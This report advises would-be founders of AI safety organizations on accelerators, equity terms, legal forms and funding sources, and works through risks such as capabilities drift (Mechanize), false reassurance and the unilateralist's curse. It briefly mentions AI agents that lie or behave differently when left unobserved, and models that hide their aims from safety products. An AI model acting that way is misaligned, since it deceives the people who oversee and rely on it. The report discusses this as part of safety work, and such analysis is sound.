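Fifty Years, a venture capital firm that backs science-based companies, runs a program called 5050 for researchers considering whether to start a company. Its AI track ran for about three months in autumn 2025, with sessions in San Francisco, Boston and online. A partnership with ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, paid for a version in London. Participants spent three to four hours a week on workshops and office hours and could keep their jobs or continue their doctorates. Mentors included a co-founder of OpenAI.

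5050 is free and takes no shares. Fifty Years says it wants more companies to exist whether or not it invests in them, but the program also lets it meet promising founders before other investors do. The University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department advertised a 16-week round with a deadline of 15 February 2026 (UW ECE, 2026). ARIA's *Activation Partners* featured the British program as recently as late October 2026. Applicants interested in safety may want to ask whether the next round has a separate AI track.

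The d/acc residencies are shorter and less like accelerators. The organizers of one planned to bring together 15 experienced builders to put Buterin's philosophy into practice. human.tech's *Building the Future in the Andes* (2025) announced another, which offered 25 people ten days together in Argentina in November 2025. Ten days may help someone find a collaborator, but founders can't count on getting the investment or months of advice that an accelerator provides.

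Y Combinator also admits some safety companies. Petersson went through the program straight after university with Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave, and described the experience in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* (January 2025). The company's first idea failed, but three weeks after changing direction it had revenue, which made it easy to raise money. Petersson admitted that the founders still had not settled on one idea and were mostly building things for a customer they liked.

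That customer had come largely through introductions from people in AI safety, and the second large one came through Y Combinator's network. Petersson valued the accelerator's community more than its advice, most of which is public. Some of the advice also needed adapting. Y Combinator tells founders to make something people want, but nobody yet feels the harm that a future AI system might cause. It also tells them that 100 passionate users are better than a million indifferent ones, on the assumption that the 100 will later become many more. But Andon Labs sold mainly to researchers, few of whom have large budgets. Petersson responded by charging more, since customers had few alternatives.

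### What 8% means for a founder

In May 2024, Entrepreneurs First offered founders in its def/acc cohort $125,000 for 8% of their company, which valued the company at about $1.56 million ($125,000 ÷ 0.08). The terms may have changed since then, so applicants may want to confirm them with the firm.

The firm's second $125,000 came through a "most favored nation" SAFE, which lets the investor adopt better terms if the company later gives them to someone else. Suppose two founders then raise $500,000 from other investors through a SAFE that values the company at no more than $5 million, and Entrepreneurs First adopts the same limit. When everyone's money converts into shares at that value, ownership looks like this, before the next round's investors receive their own shares:

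| Owner | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| Two founders together | 80.5% |
| Other investors | 10% |
| Entrepreneurs First, original shares | 7% |
| Entrepreneurs First, from its SAFE | 2.5% |

Each founder keeps about 40%, a reasonable deal for someone who arrived without a company. The investor's position better explains the pressure founders then face. If Entrepreneurs First backed 20 such companies, it would invest $5 million. If 19 of them failed, its 9.5% of the last one would have to be worth $5 million for it to break even, so that company would have to sell for about $53 million. Stipends, staff costs and later investors would all raise that figure.

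A company that made a steady profit of $300,000 a year from a device for checking compliance with an AI treaty might be very useful, but it would be a poor investment for the accelerator. 5050 doesn't take shares, but it also favors commercial potential, since it teaches founders to look for huge problems that are also good business opportunities.

### The companies so far

TamperSec is the clearest AI safety example among the companies with a known connection to these routes. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, November 2025) lists it as one of six venture-backed AI security startups launched that year, alongside AISLE, Theorem, Virtue AI, Lucid Computing and Ulyssean. Some of the year's new companies had gone through Y Combinator.

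Specialist investors fund similar companies without running a program. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, now runs the Safe AI Fund. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he named three of the fund's investments, which are listed in the table with companies that came through other routes.

| Company | Route or investor | What it sells or plans to sell | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
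| TamperSec | Entrepreneurs First, Catalyze | Tamper detection for AI servers | Could use up to $1.5 million when Catalyze introduced it |
| Andon Labs | Y Combinator | Tests of AI agents, mainly for researchers | Raised money after the program; amount not stated |
| Red Queen Bio | Fifty Years is an investor | Defenses against AI-enabled biological threats | $15 million seed round |
| Lucid Computing | Safe AI Fund | Proof of where an AI model is running | Amount not stated |
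| AI Underwriting Company | Safe AI Fund | Insurance standards for AI agents | Amount not stated |
| Chimera Cybersecurity | Safe AI Fund | AI-based protection for small businesses | Amount not stated |

Red Queen Bio grew out of an existing biotechnology company, HelixNano, and there is no sign that its founders took part in 5050. The $15 million it raised is therefore evidence that investors will fund biological defense, but not that 5050 produces such companies.

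Neither Entrepreneurs First nor Fifty Years seems to have published separate results for its safety track. Fifty Years reported 340 participants and 78 companies from all its 5050 programs by autumn 2025, with 95% raising seed money. The companies it names work on things like DNA sequencing, autonomous sailboats and cancer treatments, and none is an AI safety company.

ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* reports that the 86 participants in the first two British cohorts, again across all subjects, founded 26 companies. These companies raised over £7.75 million, or about £300,000 each. One raised £1.5 million, and the others averaged about £250,000. This is a respectable result for researchers who often arrived unsure whether they wanted to found anything. The format seems able to produce companies, but it is still unclear how many people on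 the AI track started one, what those companies sell or whether they were still operating in late 2026.

### The case for paying customers

Ralston compared AI safety with cybersecurity, which he described as a $300 billion industry that helped the internet economy grow. People buy things online partly because they trust the systems that handle their money, and he expects companies to adopt AI faster if they can buy good protection. He also thinks philanthropy and regulation alone will not bring safety to a large enough scale.

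The comparison works best where the buyer suffers the loss. A shop pays for security because it loses money and reputation when thieves steal its customers' data. An AI developer has less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Insurance or liability law could change that by making the developer pay for the risk, so the AI Underwriting Company's standards may matter more than they first appear to. Ralston conceded that purely commercial solutions were unlikely to address the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI and permanent authoritarian rule.

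*AI Safety Needs Startups* (Landes and Mawby, 2026) makes the fullest case for safety companies. Josh Landes helped create BlueDot's Incubator Week, and Lysander Mawby, a graduate of the first one, was building a safety company, so both had an interest in the conclusion. They accept that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but argue that companies still have better feedback, more money and easier ways to reach users than nonprofits do.

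A company soon learns whether customers want its product, while a research group can satisfy its funders for years without anyone using its results. Executives can also buy a product without first being persuaded about existential risk. Once companies can buy a protection, a government can require them to have it.

Landes and Mawby also think safety efforts concentrate too much on the leading AI developers. A request to an AI agent passes through several companies' systems before it has any effect, and a startup could add a check at each step, much as a shop's terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the bank can each stop a fraudulent card payment. This is a good argument about misuse and accidents among ordinary customers, but it helps less with a model that a developer uses only internally, because the outside checks don't apply to it.

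They put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025 and noted that one AI startup, Flapping Airplanes, had raised $180 million in one round, about as much as some of the largest safety funders give in a year. Their argument about money has weakened since then, because Coefficient Giving's spending has grown well beyond $180 million. But a company refused by one investor still has more places to turn than a nonprofit, which has only a few large funders to approach.

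Market forecasts are weaker evidence. Petersson called the market for AI safety very small but said people expected it to grow a lot. Even an accurate forecast of spending on AI assurance may be a poor measure of safety, since much of the money could go on paperwork that helps a bank satisfy its regulator.

### Where customers and safety part ways

Jacques Thibodeau went back and forth for three years on whether to build a company or a nonprofit. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (2025), he reported that it was hard to find an important safety problem with a large enough market outside cybersecurity and evaluations. Founders could therefore give up on a company, build one that avoided the important problems, or follow their instincts and build something controversial. The Safe AI Fund's portfolio fits his account of the market, since most of the products Ralston lists,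 apart from insurance and fact-checking, are some form of security.

The requests in Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* are more ambitious and show where a customer's interests can differ from the public's. For each idea, the last column below gives an objection that Fifty Years does not raise.

| Company Fifty Years would like to back | What the customer would pay for | What might go wrong |
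|---|---|---|
| Oversight of groups of AI agents | Agents that work reliably at a reasonable cost | Better agents spread faster than the oversight improves |
| Interpretability tools for developers | Models with custom behavior, especially in regulated industries | Customers want control over answers, not evidence of hidden goals |
| Highly secure data centers | Protection from spies and thieves | The owner can still use the model recklessly |
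| Controlled access for outside researchers | Outside testing without leaks | The developer that pays also chooses who gets access |
| Evaluations for mental health | Warning of conversations that could harm users | The work has little to do with catastrophic risk |

The first idea has the most serious problem. Fifty Years presents it as a way to make multi-agent systems ready for commercial use, and customers would certainly pay for that. But one commenter on Landes and Mawby's essay thought AI's current mistakes were significantly slowing its development. A product that stopped those mistakes could make AI more widely used and more powerful before anyone had solved the deeper problems. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that money and national security were driving the race and would keep driving it. The disagreement matters less for a product like data center security, which protects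 the model without making it much more useful.

Investors also put pressure on founders. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio and wants more safety startups, agreed that founders may work on what appeals to investors instead of what matters most, but hoped that investors who care about AI safety would think further ahead than others. Some probably do, but a company that grows will usually need money from less patient investors too. One commenter on *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* had seen several companies fail because the founders' goals, vague business plan and duties to investors were incompatible. The commenter recommended forming a public benefit corporation, though this does not guarantee that directors will put the public benefit first.

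Landes and Mawby replied to such worries by pointing out that research groups have bad incentives of their own, such as pleasing grantmakers and publishing at prestigious conferences, and that a company that drifts from its mission may be correcting a bad plan. The second point is true if the founders had misunderstood what users needed, but it is much less reassuring if they understood the risk correctly and nobody wanted to pay to reduce it. Revenue looks the same in both cases, so a safety company needs a second measure of success that its sales team does not control.

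Nielsen described the underlying problem as one of public goods, which benefit many people who do not pay for them. In his example, the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Pathogen detection, the clearest example of a defensive technology, has the same problem. A wastewater sensor protects the whole region, including towns that never bought one. Accelerators may not find such companies attractive unless governments buy their products in advance or philanthropists fund their first few years.

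### Two companies and Thibodeau's questions

Thibodeau, whose own company, Coordinal, was automating safety research, offered questions rather than a checklist. They included whether a startup that slightly speeds up AI can make up for it by solving a central safety problem, whether some products do harm no matter who sells them, and how the company should organize itself. His possible examples of harmful products were environments for training AI agents, software that helps models complete longer tasks, and tests of how well AI can do AI research.

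Oliver Habryka replied that nearly all startups are good for the world and that the harmful exceptions mostly try to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. To be substantially good for safety, a company has to do more than avoid harm.

**TamperSec** raises little concern about speeding up AI development, because a box that detects tampering does not make a model more capable. Better security might, however, make a developer slightly more comfortable training a dangerous one. The box addresses theft and verification, which are important problems, but it would not make a misaligned model behave well. Customers can already use the protection against theft, while the larger benefit, for verification, depends on governments reaching an agreement. If a large customer asked for a way to open the box without leaving evidence, agreeing might win the sale but would make the product useless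 to inspectors. The company would face this conflict even as the public benefit corporation it planned to become.

Andon Labs is harder to judge because it sells tests. A realistic test can show a developer that its agent lies or behaves strangely when left alone, and researchers usually want accurate results. But a developer could also use the test to train a more capable agent, which would make the test one of the products Thibodeau worries about. Much depends on whether the company's contracts let customers train on its tests and whether it can publish bad results.

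Petersson used a formula much like Brinkman and plex's, with magnitude and direction as its factors. He thought some people in AI safety worried so much about direction that they never built anything large, but he also acknowledged that growth can bring employees who don't share the mission and investors who vote for profit. For a company still relying on its customers to lead it to an idea, choosing the next large customer is therefore a decision about safety as well as sales. TamperSec seems the safer bet of the two on Thibodeau's questions, but Andon Labs could do more to reveal dangerous behavior if it keeps control of how developers use its tests.

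## First funding and legal form

A team leaving a program has to choose a legal form and find enough money for roughly the next eighteen months. The legal form and the funding source limit each other, because many funders fund only certain kinds of organization.

### Four legal forms

In the United States, a new AI safety team usually has four options.

| Form | Grants | Investment | Pay | Changing later |
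|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscally sponsored project | Through the sponsor, which usually keeps a percentage | None | Often through the sponsor's payroll, under its rules | Can become its own nonprofit if the sponsor agrees |
| Own nonprofit | Directly from most foundations and donors | Loans, but no shares to sell | Salaries that the board can defend as reasonable | Hard to turn into a company, because its assets must stay in charitable use |
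| Public benefit corporation | From some funders, for work with a charitable purpose | Shares and SAFEs | Salaries and shares | Shareholders can vote to drop the public purpose |
| Ordinary company | Rarely | Shares and SAFEs | Salaries and shares | Shareholders can vote to add a public purpose |

A fiscal sponsor is usually the quickest way to start accepting grants, since a new nonprofit may wait months for tax exemption. The sponsor keeps part of the team's funding and takes some control over hiring and contracts. It may also own what the project produces, so founders who later want to form a company might have to pay the sponsor for code they wrote.

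A team can also put off choosing a legal form. Coefficient Giving makes its smallest founder grants to people without a legal entity, and expects them to have one, or a fiscal sponsor, only at the next stage. Someone who accepts a grant as an individual may owe income tax on it, so it helps to check before writing a budget.

*Don't default to nonprofit* suggests choosing a legal form by asking who will pay, since any organization tends to drift towards whatever brings in money. Founders should therefore look for the funding source that comes closest to rewarding the good they want to do. That is probably customers for a device that stops thieves from copying a model, and probably donors for a public investigation of an AI incident.

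Coefficient Giving warns founders that a nonprofit has no growing revenue to show that its work is succeeding, and that a safety company's revenue won't necessarily track its impact. One commenter on *AI Safety Needs Startups* was extremely wary of safety startups, saying they had a very bad record of sticking to their safety goals.

The public benefit corporation suits founders who may need both grants and investment. Coefficient Giving will consider funding one if its work has a charitable purpose, but doesn't expect to fund other kinds of company. It warns that grants to for-profits take longer, and offers to pass the best proposals it can't fund to investors who care about safety.

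Coefficient Giving also invests in companies. Since October 2026, its standard practice has been to give any shares it receives from AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity. *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026) explains that it does this so it can fund AI policy work without a financial interest in those companies. A founder who accepts such an investment will therefore have a malaria charity as a shareholder, and the charity will probably know very little about AI.

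Changing legal form in the middle of an application can delay a team by months. Coordinal Research applied to the Long-Term Future Fund as a for-profit, then told the fund it was becoming a nonprofit. The fund did not support for-profits, and the change came too late for that round, so it rejected the application. The team would have to reapply in the next round.

### Small grants, credits and investors

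Catalyze Impact's network for nonprofits, the Seed Funding Circle, was meant to give new organizations about $50,000 to $300,000. In its announcement for the February 2025 round, Catalyze Impact expected two rounds a year with three to six proposals each, mostly from its own program. Members could choose grants themselves or leave the choice to regrantors who knew the field.

The circle could not promise anyone a grant, because members could skip any round. Twenty members giving the minimum of $15,000 a year could fund one grant of $300,000 or six of $50,000, so a few larger donors would have greatly increased the total. With no cohort open in late 2026, Catalyze may have few new proposals to show its donors, so founders should ask whether the rounds still take place.

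Two organizations that recently received large grants may also help new teams. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, will use part of it to incubate new organizations, and has been hiring staff for that work. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its grant to outside alignment research and shared services for the field, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Kairos and Resolution may suit small research groups better than a large funder would, though neither has said how much it will give them.

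Some companies give computing credits instead of cash. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models, to people doing safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Credits free up money for salaries only if the team can use them. Coordinal had credits from Amazon's cloud service, but limits on its account kept it from using them for its most important experiments, so it had to pay another provider.

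Companies can also approach investors who care about safety. Geoff Ralston's fund provides $100,000 through a SAFE with a $10 million cap, plus weekly office hours, according to the AI-written listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. If the SAFE converts at the cap, the investor gets about 1% of the company, while Surplus took about 5% for the same sum. Surplus also provided an office and twelve weeks of support, so the two offers are not directly comparable.

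### Project Tailwind

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, offers grants that start where many of the smaller sources stop.

| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | Launch the organization and expand it |
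| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not fixed | Start an organization with an exceptional team, or expand a proven one |

Coefficient Giving runs pitch days and workshops with other organizations, in addition to the open call, talent scouts and direct outreach. It offers a bounty for successful referrals but does not state the amount.

Coefficient Giving aims to decide and pay quickly after the pitch meeting, the last step in its selection process. It does not expect to answer every submission and may close the call if too many arrive. Silence could mean a rejection or an unread submission, so it makes sense for applicants to set their own deadline for seeking other funding. Founders outside the United States may wait longer for their money.

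Coefficient Giving also advises anyone unwilling to put considerable time into the work over several years to look for a job at an existing organization instead of founding one. It suggests using part of a pre-seed grant to talk to people already working on the problem. This is useful, but it would be better to have at least the first few of those conversations before applying, because a founder with a grant and a new job title will find it harder to conclude that nobody needs the organization.

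### Larger totals and larger grants

Tailwind is part of an increase in Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety, from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

It has also simplified approval, and a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. But much of the money goes to a few organizations. Four of them account for almost $350 million, to be spent over several years: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, $68 million for the research group Epoch AI and $50 million for Kairos.

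Resolution is the best example of a large first grant. It launched in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution will pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff.

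Resolution was a new organization, but its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was already a senior alignment researcher. Its grant shows that a funder will pay for a large plan at once if it trusts the person leading it. An unknown founder is unlikely to get the same treatment, and the grant provides little evidence of how a first-time founder gains that trust.

### What Anthropic's listing may add

Much of the expected new money depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described three separate pools of shares for charity.

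| Pool | Approximate value | When money could move | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet | The company has already contributed the shares |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | About half the staff take part |
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Not legally binding, and the founders can withdraw it |

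The first two values use the 23 November share price of $87.64, and the third uses the offering price of $83. Some of the money will take longer to reach charities because employees can give shares to donor-advised funds, which are charitable giving accounts with no deadline for paying out.

AI safety will get only part of the money. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share, and the co-founders have not decided who will receive their money. But 1% of the first two pools would be about $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving had expected to pass in 2026.

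Forecasts of giving to all causes are larger still. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, estimated roughly $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

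A team that starts in December 2026 should not count on this money in its first year. Most employees cannot begin donating until spring, and they will then need time to choose whom to fund. The money could arrive in time for a second grant in 2028, if share prices hold up. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding organizations now partly so they will be ready to use later donations.

Chen asked in October about an 80% fall in prices. A fall that large would shrink the first two pools from about $144 billion to $29 billion. That would still be a lot of money, but donors might delay their gifts.

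Funding can also put a group's independence at risk. Stan (September 2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A group that investigates a company's failures could therefore weaken its own donors' finances. This matters even if no donor makes a threat, because a founder can work out what kind of report might upset donors.

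Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake in the company to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, AsiaOne reports. This removes a personal motive, but if that nonprofit's shares pay for future grants, the size of those grants will still depend on Anthropic. An organization that evaluates AI companies has particularly good reason to look for a second funder whose wealth comes from something else, and to ask for as much of each grant as possible upfront.

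### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research ran out of time just before much of this money became available. After MATS, Ronak Mehta left a job as a machine learning engineer and joined Catalyze's pilot. He wanted to build a system that could repeat a published experiment with one change at a researcher's request. AI agents would write the code, run the experiment, and return a report and a record of their work. Mehta expected AI to speed up research in any case and wanted safety research to benefit early.

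Mehta's first partnership at Catalyze ended in late January 2025, and he then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau. They spent much of the next few months applying for grants from ARIA, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute, but none of the applications succeeded. In April, a contact from a shared office put Mehta back in touch with a funder who had rejected both founders' pitches at Catalyze. Mehta spent about three hours writing one email, and the funder invested $125,000 through a SAFE.

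Thibodeau wrote in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* that the founders had been moving towards a nonprofit for two months but still wondered whether a company could bring more money into the field. Mehta eventually got tired of the question and spent a day registering an ordinary Delaware company, which the two owned equally. Grants had been slow, and they thought a company might raise its next round faster.

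In September they joined Fifty Years' 5050 program. Mehta said he and the others on its AI safety track learned that they would have to give up much of their safety plan to attract strong funding. The safety work investors would back was mostly security software that sits between a company and its AI models. Mehta and Thibodeau stopped working together in October. Mehta began working with another co-founder in November and parted from him in late January 2026. Both splits were friendly, but he had to deal with shares, ownership of the code and fair compensation.

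He then made a final attempt alone. He ran his system on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution. The system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 over about a month and $30,000 of computing. But a friend who tried the version for users in February could not work out how to use it. Mehta was exhausted and decided to stop unless he found funding.

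Coefficient Giving had been talking to him since December and was interested in a team that could automatically replicate research. He proposed a one-year budget of $1 million, including three engineers or researchers, the equivalent of two full-time contractors, a half-time head of operations and $250,000 for computing. Coefficient Giving declined in April, saying he did not have enough research experience. By then, newer models could match or beat his RE-Bench results.

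The most unusual lesson Mehta drew from this, in May 2026, was that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than no grant, because it keeps the founder trying without providing enough to finish. He had been spending $5,000 of his savings a month while waiting up to six months for funders to reply. He thought he had needed six to twelve months free of fundraising.

The size of the grant was one of several problems. Mehta thought he had been too careful with the $125,000 and should have run the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier. He kept adding features and showed the system to too few people. AI companies were also building similar tools much faster, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made one of his early tools unnecessary. With more money he might have found this out sooner, but he would still have had to find something the companies were not going to build.

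He also regretted refusing to estimate how much his work would reduce the risk from AI, because he thought funders wanted a number. One reader replied that such numbers are arbitrary and that refusing to invent them is reasonable. A founder can address both concerns by estimating a more direct result of the work, such as how many researcher-hours the system would save, and stating which steps from there to lower risk are guesses.

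Mehta wished he had trusted his doubts about co-founders and either separated sooner or worked alone from the start. But he also said he had been doing three jobs: running an organization, research, and cloud engineering. He probably needed colleagues, but they could have been employees if he had been able to pay them.

### How long the money lasts

Mehta calculated that more than half of $125,000 would go to computing and contractors. If exactly half did, $62,500 would remain, enough to pay two people $5,000 a month each for about six months. That is a low wage in the San Francisco Bay Area, and payroll taxes and health insurance would shorten the period further. The table shows other amounts under the same assumption.

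| First money | Left for two salaries | Months at $5,000 each | Months at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, bottom of Catalyze's range | $25,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| $125,000, Coordinal's investment | $62,500 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| $200,000, Tailwind's minimum | $100,000 | 10 | 5 |
| $300,000, top of Catalyze's range | $150,000 | 15 | 7.5 |
| $720,000 | $360,000 | 36 | 18 |

Even Tailwind's smallest grant would not support a team like Coordinal for eighteen months, because it would leave each founder less than $2,800 a month. A team with these costs would need about $720,000 to pay two people $10,000 a month over that period, which is well within the pre-seed range. A policy group or training program with few computing costs could operate on roughly half as much.

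Founders who apply now have some advantages that Coordinal lacked. Coordinal's $1 million budget would fit into Tailwind's lowest tier, and founders can apply for more money within three months if the work is going well. They also don't need to settle the legal form first. Four months before Tailwind began, Mehta wrote that he was pessimistic about starting new organizations under the funding conditions at the time.

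Coordinal was rejected because of limited research experience, and that reason still applies because more money does not give a founder more experience. Coefficient Giving says it also values other strengths, such as building security-critical systems and scaling organizations, so a similar founder might now have a better chance with a different project. Its fastest published decisions took 12 days and six weeks, and both were for people with exceptional records. Its talks with Coordinal lasted about four months, and few other funders could have covered Coordinal's budget.

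A team that can raise only $125,000 should therefore choose a smaller project. Coordinal's could have been the RE-Bench experiments, which cost about $30,000 and produced results a funder could check. Mehta could have run them before building an application for others to use, and then decided whether he still needed a company.

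## Harms from founding and how programs can limit them

Coordinal Research's founders lost money and more than a year of work, but the organization did little harm to anyone else. Other new organizations could do more harm by speeding up the technology they meant to make safer, convincing people that a dangerous system is safe, or taking good staff from teams that need them. Founder programs help more people start organizations, so they will sometimes help start harmful ones, but they also meet founders early enough to prevent some of the damage.

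### Mechanize and the move into capabilities work

The best-known disputed case is Mechanize, which three people from the research group Epoch AI announced in April 2025. Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had been researchers there (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). According to the job site Welcome to the Jungle, Besiroglu had also been a research scientist at MIT and had led strategy and operations at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Barnett had been a data scientist at Metaculus and had written scripts for Rational Animations, which makes animated videos.

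Mechanize wants to automate all work, starting with software engineering. It sells simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, to the leading AI companies. A model attempts a task there, such as fixing a program, and the environment grades the result. The AI company uses the grades to train the model. A test of an AI agent also consists of a task and a way to grade it, so people who know how to measure agents can start improving agents without learning much new.

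The three founders of Mechanize had doubted the usual arguments for catastrophic risk before they left Epoch, so Mechanize is not a safety startup that abandoned its purpose. Epoch studies trends in AI, and its staff disagree about how dangerous the technology is. No founder program seems to have helped the three start Mechanize. Critics were angry partly because Epoch had received money from Open Philanthropy, though there is no sign that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize. The head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu, one of the founders, a traitor. Besiroglu argued that people would earn more in jobs that AI cannot do, and that they also have income from sources other than wages. His argument addresses worries about employment but not about losing control of AI.

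A better defense is that other companies would have done the same work. Fortune (2026) reported that Deeptune, which builds similar environments, raised $43 million in March. Annualized revenue at Fleet, another competitor, grew from $1 million to more than $60 million in less than a year, according to a source quoted by The Information. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Mechanize had raised only $9.1 million when Google began discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license its technology and hire some of its staff. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. But if Google was willing to pay anything like that price, it probably thought its other suppliers could not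 easily replace this team. The work would have happened without Mechanize, but perhaps more slowly or less well.

A program can ask applicants what they think about AI risk and what they would do if a developer offered to buy their tests for training. It can also make grants on the condition that tests built with the money are not used for training. Neither precaution would stop founders from leaving to start a different company, and California, where many of these companies operate, does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

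### False reassurance and damaging advocacy

A weak safety product can do harm if people rely on it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed, and the banks selling those investments paid for the ratings. A startup paid by AI developers to audit their models would have a similar reason to be lenient.

Even a product that works as advertised can give false comfort. Suppose a startup stops coding agents from deleting customers' files, and customers then give the agents access to more systems, although the product does nothing about a model that hides what it is trying to do. The usual reply is that companies will deploy agents anyway, so fixing some faults is better than fixing none. That is right if failures get worse gradually, because each fix prevents some harm, but it is less convincing if small failures are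 the only warning before a very large one, because fixing them removes the warning.

As a safeguard, an outsider can plant known faults and publish how many the product finds. If it finds 14 out of 20, customers can see that it missed 30% of them. The startup should also state which dangers it does not test for, preferably before its first sale.

A new advocacy group can also damage other groups' credibility with legislators. If it tells them that a particular model will cause a disaster within a year and nothing happens, the next group may find it harder to get a meeting, even if its claims are careful. Kidd, who generally thinks small safety organizations can do little damage, named a toxic advocacy group as an exception.

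But groups that insiders find embarrassing can be useful allies. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes how supporters of Donald Trump, including Steve Bannon, joined child-safety campaigners and the group Encode AI to defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. A program that supported only moderate, well-connected advocates would miss such alliances, so programs should care more about a group's accuracy than its tone. Before a campaign begins, an opponent of the group's policy could check the group's factual claims, and the founders could call the organizations already talking to the same officials.

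### What a new team takes from others

When Mechanize started, Epoch lost a co-founder and other researchers. Epoch survived and has since received a $68 million grant, but a smaller team might struggle after such a loss. If a researcher who supervises four people leaves to found an organization, and finding a successor takes six months, those four people lose a combined two years of supervised work. The new organization has to make up for that loss before it produces a net benefit.

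Senior people also leave for AI companies, and a departure can give a junior colleague the chance to lead. A program should still ask each founder to say who will take over their current work, and be willing to delay the start or pay them part-time during a handover. It should not ask organizations to agree not to hire each other's staff, because such agreements can break US competition law.

New teams can also duplicate work. Mehta and Thibodeau discovered their overlap because they were in the same program, but most founders will not find out this way. Duplication is worthwhile when nobody knows which approach will succeed and the teams are trying different ones. Two incident reporting services that ask the same companies for the same confidential records are much harder to justify. Programs could share a short list of projects that founders are pursuing or have abandoned, with the founders'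 permission. The abandoned projects may be more useful to list, since founders usually don't announce them.

### Organizations and founders who carry on too long

An organization pays salaries, so its staff have a reason to keep it open after the problem has changed or someone else has solved it. The March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects once there was a vaccine. That was arguably a good use of an experienced organization, and an AI safety group could change direction for equally good reasons. The danger is that staff look for a new purpose to keep the organization open, without asking whether another team would serve that purpose better. Someone outside the organization should review any large change of purpose as if it were a new application.

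Founders can also carry on too long at their own expense, as Mehta did. Adults are entitled to take such risks, but founders who believe that AI could soon cause a catastrophe may find it especially hard to stop, and the people around them may praise the sacrifice. A program can privately ask each founder to set a limit on how much of their savings they will spend, and later check whether they have kept to it. The person who asks should have no say over the founder's grant, because otherwise the founder has a reason to say that everything is fine.

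### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project may go ahead even if all the would-be founders mean well and have reasonably good judgement, because it takes only one of them to start it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone. The person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act.

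Imagine ten people considering a project whose true value is −1, so nobody should start it. Each person's estimate is off by a random, independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. For that to happen, the person's error must be greater than 1. With normally distributed errors, the chance is about 16%. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is

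1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

With ten people, that comes to about 82%.

An incubator can make this worse by adding founders. With twenty people, the chance rises to 97%. Recruiting optimists has a similar effect. If each of the original ten overestimated projects by half a point on average, the chance would also be about 97%. Publishing a list of ideas can add founders too, since it shows many people the same project.

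An incubator can also help by getting people to judge the project together. This table applies the same assumptions to the harmful project and to a good one worth +1. The reviewers are extra people who make the same kind of errors as the founders.

| How people decide | Harmful project starts | Good project starts |
|---|---|---|
| Any of ten people can start it | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| One of the ten wants to start it, and one reviewer must agree | 13% | 84% |
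| One of the ten wants to start it, and all five reviewers must agree | Under 0.1% | 42% |
| At least six of the ten vote for it | 0.2% | 99% |
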